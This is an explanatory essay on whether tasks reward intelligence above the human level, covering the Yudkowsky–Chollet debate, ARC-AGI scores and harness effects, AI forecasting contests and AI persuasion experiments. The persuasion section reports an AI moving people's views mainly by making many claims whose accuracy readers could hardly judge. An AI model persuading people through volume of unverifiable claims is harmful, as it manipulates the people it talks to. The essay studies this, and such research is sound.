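For machines, Yudkowsky relies on the example of Go. Human players learn from stronger players and from centuries of recorded games, and nobody could work it all out alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a large store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and far surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between this and what civilisation did, since humanity had no teachers either. But they differ in at least one important way, because a Go program can play millions of games in three days and get each result immediately,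 while nobody can rerun an epidemic or a marriage a million times. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without culture where it can easily generate its own experience.

### Geniuses and bottlenecks

Chollet argues that if problem-solving depended mainly on the brain, people with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they mostly live ordinary lives. Aaronson replied by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

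Yudkowsky answers that people differ too little for geniuses to be a useful test. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein's brain had the same parts as everyone else's. Human brain volumes vary by only about 10 percent, so the achievements of the cleverest people are very weak evidence about a mind far outside that range. The same reasoning also works against Yudkowsky, because it means that von Neumann's career is no evidence that a much larger mind would achieve much more.

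Chollet gives a better version of the claim in an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He says a genius achieves something only by meeting a great problem at the right time, and that many people today may be like Einstein when he was still a patent clerk. That may well be true of people, but a developer who had one such machine mind could run thousands of copies and give each a different problem, so machines could partly avoid wasting talent this way.

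Chollet therefore claims that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck, and the rest of his essay depends on this claim. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet sees no sign that opportunities have since outgrown our mental capacity. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

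Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. A simple formula shows how much this assumes. If w is the share of research time spent waiting for things that don't speed up, and thinking becomes s times faster, the work as a whole becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

times faster. With s at 1,000, a fiftyfold gain requires w to be about 2 percent. If researchers now spend 10 percent of their time waiting, the gain is tenfold, and if they spend half, it is only twofold. Faster researchers would reorganise their work to wait less, as Yudkowsky expects, so the formula is too pessimistic. Still, he and Chollet both accept that bottlenecks exist, and their disagreement comes down to the size of w, which must differ greatly between fields. It is probably small in mathematics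 and large in medicine, where trials take years. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's use of AI had sped up its research suggests that human thinking was a real part of the bottleneck there.

Chollet also says that science has progressed only at a steady pace even though each discovery helps with the next. He thinks physics advanced no more from 1950 to 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy, and he cites the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that improvement can compound.

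The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them on his blog, Windows on Theory. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why a person changed history, and gives the example of William James Sidis, a prodigy whose life he calls rather sad. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use each advance to make others. In his view, a simulated population of average people would also speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. He expects most of the acceleration to come from better tools, without anyone needing to build an artificial genius. Barak thus expects AI to have large effects and pose real dangers, but he does not accept that raw intelligence is the main cause.

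### Knowledge that accumulates

Yudkowsky often responds to Chollet's general claims by asking why they don't also prove that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. This is a good test of a sweeping argument, but it assumes that humans are cleverer because of their brains.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that much of human intelligence comes from accumulated culture. He says people live by techniques that built up over many generations and that no individual could work out alone. He cites the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people prepared with care, but they skipped some of the steps and the plant was probably poisoning them. Although they were intelligent and strongly motivated by hunger, they could not work out the full method themselves.

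Henrich also cites tests by Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others. Toddlers are far from adult ability, so the tests don't rule out other advantages of human brains, and Henrich doesn't claim they do. He thinks that once there was a lot worth learning, better learners left more offspring, so culture helped to enlarge the brain.

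If he is right, comparing human and chimpanzee brains is a poor way to measure the returns to brain size, because some of the difference comes from what humans built up over many generations. The cultural account also weakens the case of critics who cite whales. An animal that can't write or make tools has trouble accumulating techniques, so its modest achievements are weak evidence of what its neurons could do.

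Machines start with a large store of human knowledge. Chinchilla trained on several thousand times as many words as a person hears in 30 years. But people have the same store, so it gives a machine an advantage only if the machine can add to it. Machines now do this in mathematics. Noahpinion, the newsletter of the economist Noah Smith, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving another old problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. These results are hard to reconcile with the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, which describes AI as derivative and treats human intelligence as a product of cooperation and shared meaning.

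Henrich's account suggests a way for machines to surpass humans without being larger. A culture's growth depends on how well each generation passes on what it knows. Human teaching is slow and loses information, whereas one machine can copy what another has learned.

Much human knowledge was never written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The method consists of countless small tricks spread among the employees, and nobody knows all of them. A model trained on text alone would not have such methods, but Smith thinks AI could learn them from cameras and sensors in the factory.

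### Whether minds fit on one line

Headroom above the human level assumes a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are so many of both that any single score depends on how someone sorts and weights them, and equally reasonable weightings would give quite different scores.

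Whether a machine or a person scores higher overall can depend on how much each ability counts. Suppose a machine scores 9 at mathematics and 2 at handling objects, and a person scores 4 and 6. If the two abilities count equally, the machine has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. If handling objects counts double, the person does, 5.3 to 4.3.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call "human-level" an unprincipled standard, since apes have broad abilities too and people do badly at many tasks that are easy for machines. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make, such as identifying a strawberry as a toy poodle. They don't think such mistakes prove that a system is stupid, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. Good scores on IQ tests are equally weak evidence of intelligence, because even if the tests track a wider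 ability in humans, they may not do so in anything else.

This is a serious problem for charts that put a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein on one axis, and for talk of intelligence growing exponentially, which assumes a scale for measuring it. It weakens the headroom argument less. If the machine in the example improved to 9 and 7, it would be ahead of the person whatever the weights. People can also check for superintelligence field by field, without an overall score. Yudkowsky is willing to drop the word. He writes that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that a similar gap between machines and people would be worrying whatever anyone called it.

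Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one system will surpass people at nearly everything. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. Smith has the impression that the remaining human advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as someone identifies them. He is talking about mental tasks, though, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel also count skills such as manual dexterity.

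### What Chollet holds now

In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and he no longer rests his case on the claim that there is no general intelligence. In his 2019 work, the ratio is roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because beyond some point each improvement is marginal. He thinks even clever people haven't quite reached the best value. He also grants that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can mostly get these from external tools.

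Even if he is right about the ratio, it limits only one of the things that determine skill. Suppose people learned at 80 percent of the best possible rate. A perfect learner would then gain only a quarter more from the same experience, but a machine could also have a thousand times as much. Nobody has measured how close people are to the limit. Smith thinks people may be near it, but he rejects the idea that groups of people with tools can do whatever machines can. Members of a group have to explain their ideas to one another in words, whereas a machine can work with a pattern too large and diffuse for anyone to explain.

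### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet also builds tests of adaptability. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) of 2019, each puzzle shows a few examples of one pattern turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as measuring how well a system generalises from a few examples to new tasks.

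The early results supported Chollet's doubts about size. The Decoder reports his observation that models as large as GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 percent, while people consistently scored above 95. Models that reason at length before answering later passed the test. Performance on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, did not depend only on size. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13 percent on its public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time for each. Chollet himself claims little for passing the first version. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog quotes him calling it the most basic test possible of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

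The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People solved all the games, and every leading model scored below 1 percent. Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise took about six months. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for October and November 2026.

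| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Inkling 2 Small nearly matches the leaders on the first test but almost completely fails the third. A high score on one kind of unfamiliar problem evidently does not guarantee ability on another, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

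Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to every customer and not designed for the test. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's memory features it scored 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7 percent with those features when its reasoning effort was set to none.

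This is good evidence for the weaker part of Chollet's 2017 claim. The same network did much better or worse depending on whether the software around it preserved its reasoning from one action to the next. But the bottleneck was a software setting, and engineers removed it in months. Not every harness helps this way. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

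The scoring also prevents ARC-AGI-3 from measuring anything above the human level. For each level of a game, the score is

(human actions / model actions)²

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. The score for a level can't exceed 100 percent, so a model that finished in half the human's actions would get no extra credit. GPT-6.2's perfect score means that it was at least as economical as a good human beginner on every level, and the test can't show how much better it might be.

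## How far tasks reward ability above the human level

ARC-AGI-3's designers chose to cap its scores, but some tasks can't reward ability above the human level however they are scored, because people already do them as well as possible. If most useful tasks were like that, premise 5, that more intelligence gets more done, would be false.

### From noughts and crosses to Go

Noughts and crosses does not reward ability above the human level. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can quickly check every possible game. The check shows that a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old.

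Weather forecasting leaves some room for ability above the human level, but small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they swamp the forecast. If the error doubled every two days, measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and measuring a hundred times more precisely would extend it by 13. In the real atmosphere, errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster, so finer measurement brings less and less extra time. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. A cleverer forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't supply the missing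 ones. Still, this limit is far above what people can do without computers, since nobody could forecast ten days ahead by looking at the sky.

Chess has much more room for ability above the human level. No human has ever reached a rating of 2,900, while the best programs are rated around 3,600. The ratings come from different sets of opponents, but a true lead of 700 points would mean odds of about 56 to one in the program's favor. Handicaps give a measure that doesn't depend on ratings. When programs first beat the world champion, a head start of one pawn was enough to give humans the advantage again. Programs can now give up 2.4 pawns, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). They may be approaching the ceiling in chess, since the best of them draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position.

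Centuries of study by clever people are poor evidence that a task leaves little room for improvement. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and professionals might reasonably have thought they were close to perfect play. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, needed only three days of training to win all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it won 89 of 100 games against a stronger version, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. But Go and chess are unusual, because both players can see everything that matters and the rules never change.

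### People with tools

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that games give a misleading idea of how far machines could surpass people. Machines win at chess, they say, because people are slow, and few real-world tasks need long calculations at high speed. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system.

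Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that biology limits human ability. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it. If they are right, the reason the human brain stopped growing matters little to the argument about machine minds.

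It is very hard for a machine to win or lose a comparison with people working with AI, because a person who merely passes on the machine's answers counts as a person working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess such a person can do little better than defer to the program. Their argument allows that people and machines together could achieve far more than people do now, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They dispute that the machines would leave people behind, but that matters more for who stays in control than for how far performance can rise above the human level.

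"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that in many areas most of the remaining error comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. The paper makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that the same will hold for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They say the predictions need some care to make precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

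### Forecasting political events

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70 percent. Someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 on average, someone who says 60 percent scores 0.22, and someone who says 70 percent scores 0.21. Nobody can expect to do better, so 0.21 is the irreducible error. But the true chance depends on what a forecaster could know. Someone with better polling might correctly say 90 percent, and the lowest possible average score would then be 0.09. Some of the error that seems to come from chance may therefore come from missing information.

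In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a website where people forecast public events, projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a separate test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about a year of progress for the models, and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026.

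In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, which often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute acknowledged that it had to extrapolate the superforecasters' performance because it had last collected their predictions in 2024. It also acknowledged that the results fit parity better than a lead for the machines.

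Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have even matched superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The 2024 human forecasts came from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. The AI systems may also be copying the market. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

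A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning program, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, though, and the questions covered only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who has worked with one of the start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition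 matches.

Metaculus also holds a stricter contest between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the programs' scores against the professionals, where zero means the two did equally well.

| Season | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
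| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Using more programs didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

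So far, machines have caught up with trained people at forecasting and have not clearly overtaken them, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to stop at about this level, and the machines have only just reached it. Two seasons with a gap near zero could mean that the programs have stopped improving or that they are still improving and are passing the human level. The change between those seasons was too small to tell which.

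### How much of the future is predictable

Alexander thinks it about 70 percent likely that machines will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves makes the opposing case. In a 2010 study he co-wrote on forecasts of sports games and film revenues, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. The simple models may already have captured most of what anyone could predict.

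Alexander answers that sport is designed to be hard to predict. Leagues cap salaries and share out new talent to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner. On the sports questions, markets score 0.04 Brier points better than a forecaster who always says 50 percent. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, the professionals score 0.13 points better than that forecaster. Some questions may involve hardly any chance. For example, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might depend almost entirely on facts about AI and economics that a clever enough forecaster could work out.

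To estimate how much room for improvement is left, he supposes the best possible AI would improve on today's best human forecasters by as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor. He uses a scale on which the original GPT-4 scores zero, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then asks what probability the AI would assign to an event that the market puts at 50 percent and that does happen.

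| Advance used for comparison | Score of the best possible AI | Average probability it gives to events that happen | Forecasts that would produce this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple statistics to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to the best team | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| From the best human chess to a three-pawn lead | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% |

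The last column, which is not Alexander's, shows that these gains are larger than they look. Suppose the market gives every event a 50 percent chance, while a well-calibrated forecaster gives half of the events 64 percent and the other half 36 percent. Among the events that happen, 64 percent will come from the first half, so the forecaster's average probability for them is 0.64² + 0.36², or 54 percent. An average gain of four points can therefore come from forecasts that differ from the market's by 14 points, which would be very useful to anyone placing bets or planning for an election.

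The estimates are weak. Alexander says that some of his figures are guesses and that he relied on AI for parts of the arithmetic. Chess does not show how predictable wars are, and the three comparisons give answers that differ threefold. Still, the estimates make it plausible that the best human forecasters are below the limit, but not so far below it that an AI could foresee events like a prophet.

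Answers to conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate, would help most with decisions. The experts Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in late 2026 thought AI was still worse at these questions than the top superforecasters. De Neufville suggests that the harder problem may be working out how to use accurate forecasts at all.

### Persuasion

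Research on persuasion has produced a clearer result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, in points relative to the control group.

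| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after training with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They were slightly more persuasive than before, though the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's.

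Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with trained debaters at persuading people. The AI led by 4.1 points, but its lead fell to zero when it had to write messages as short and slow as the debaters'. At full speed it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed, and the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

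These results support part of what Narayanan and Kapoor say and contradict another part. At human speed, the AI was no better than the best trained people, so its arguments were probably no better than theirs. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, and in this one the AI's whole lead seems to come from speed. People with prepared text to paste might narrow the gap, but the experimenters disabled copying and pasting. Nobody has yet tested the AI against a team of people with simple tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise in their prediction.

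The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

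These results still don't show people being persuaded to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. By that standard, their prediction about persuasion remains untested. It will be hard to test, because an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that talks people into serious harm. The results do undermine the broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit at persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers.

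The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. To change opinions permanently, a machine would probably have to keep talking to people, and it might not be able to get their attention.

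### Where experts fail to become skilled

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal, and asks whether people are close to the limits of prediction in general. Critics of the headroom argument such as Neil Lawrence say the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much beyond a certain point. Sotala agrees that the limits are real, but points out that this doesn't mean people are near them.

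Sotala's evidence comes from research on human experts, who recognise situations they have met before and know what should happen next. He gives the example of a firefighter who ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. People gain this kind of knowledge only if they find out quickly and reliably whether they were right. Sotala reprints a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while court judges, stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly.

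Poor performance by experts could mean that the task has no room for skill, as with picking lottery numbers, or that the experts never received the feedback they needed. Intelligence analysts, for example, forecast political events, and later research found that some people are very good at this. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of the field's poor record therefore came from weak forecasting rather than chance, which researchers could discover only by scoring forecasts.

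Machines can get feedback that people can't. The start-ups behind the forecasting programs give them the information available on some past date, have them forecast events that have since happened, and then change the program and try again on the same questions. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. The record of past events is finite, though, and a program that has practised on it too often may predict past events better than future ones. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence by getting better at simulating events and recognising patterns, and that it might do so fairly quickly. His argument makes this plausible but doesn't measure how large the improvement would be.

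### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies an idea from economics to tasks where intelligence helps but isn't enough. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and training more pilots does little good if it has run out of planes. He suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would help with a task, given everything else the task needs.

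He lists five things that could hold back a very able mind. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an extremely powerful AI might forecast them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change slow things down. Physical laws set limits that no mind can break, such as the speed of light.

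Amodei thinks several of these limits weaken over time. A clever researcher can design an experiment that uses cells in a dish instead of live animals, or build a better instrument to collect the missing data. Researchers can't get around chaos or physical law this way. His position is milder than Chollet's view that the environment is now the bottleneck, because he expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles.

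Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. Even with instant thinking, that would be possible only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of research time, which seems too low for medicine. Amodei argues that many trials take so long because the drugs barely work, and that researchers can test a very effective drug much faster, as they did with the Covid vaccines. His forecast therefore depends less on how fast a machine thinks than on whether it can find much better drugs to test.
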